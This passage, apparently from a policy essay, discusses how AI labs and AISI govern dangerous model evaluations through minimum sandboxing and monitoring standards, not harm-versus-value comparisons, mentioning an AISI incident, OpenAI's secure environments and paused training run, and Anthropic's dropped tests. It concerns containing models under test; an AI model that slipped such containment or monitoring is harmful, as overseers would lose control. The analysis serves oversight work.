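None of these rules explicitly compares the harm a test might cause with what it might reveal. They set a minimum standard of containment and monitoring, and a test that meets the standard can go ahead even if its result could not change a decision. Knowing that tests are becoming more dangerous did not lead to such a comparison either. AISI wrote in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, almost a year before its own incident, that more capable models are harder to test safely.

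A minimum standard is easier to apply than a calculation when nobody can estimate the hazard well. It also gives a clear reason to stop, since staff can more easily check whether a sandbox has an internet connection than agree on the value of another run. But it doesn't limit the number of runs, so it doesn't limit the total hazard.

Some decisions seem to reflect a judgment about what a test is worth. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, and Anthropic presumably decided that the public tests it dropped were not worth the effort of making them safe. Neither company has given figures for these choices. When OpenAI put its largest training run on hold, it also didn't say how much evidence of alignment would be enough to start it.
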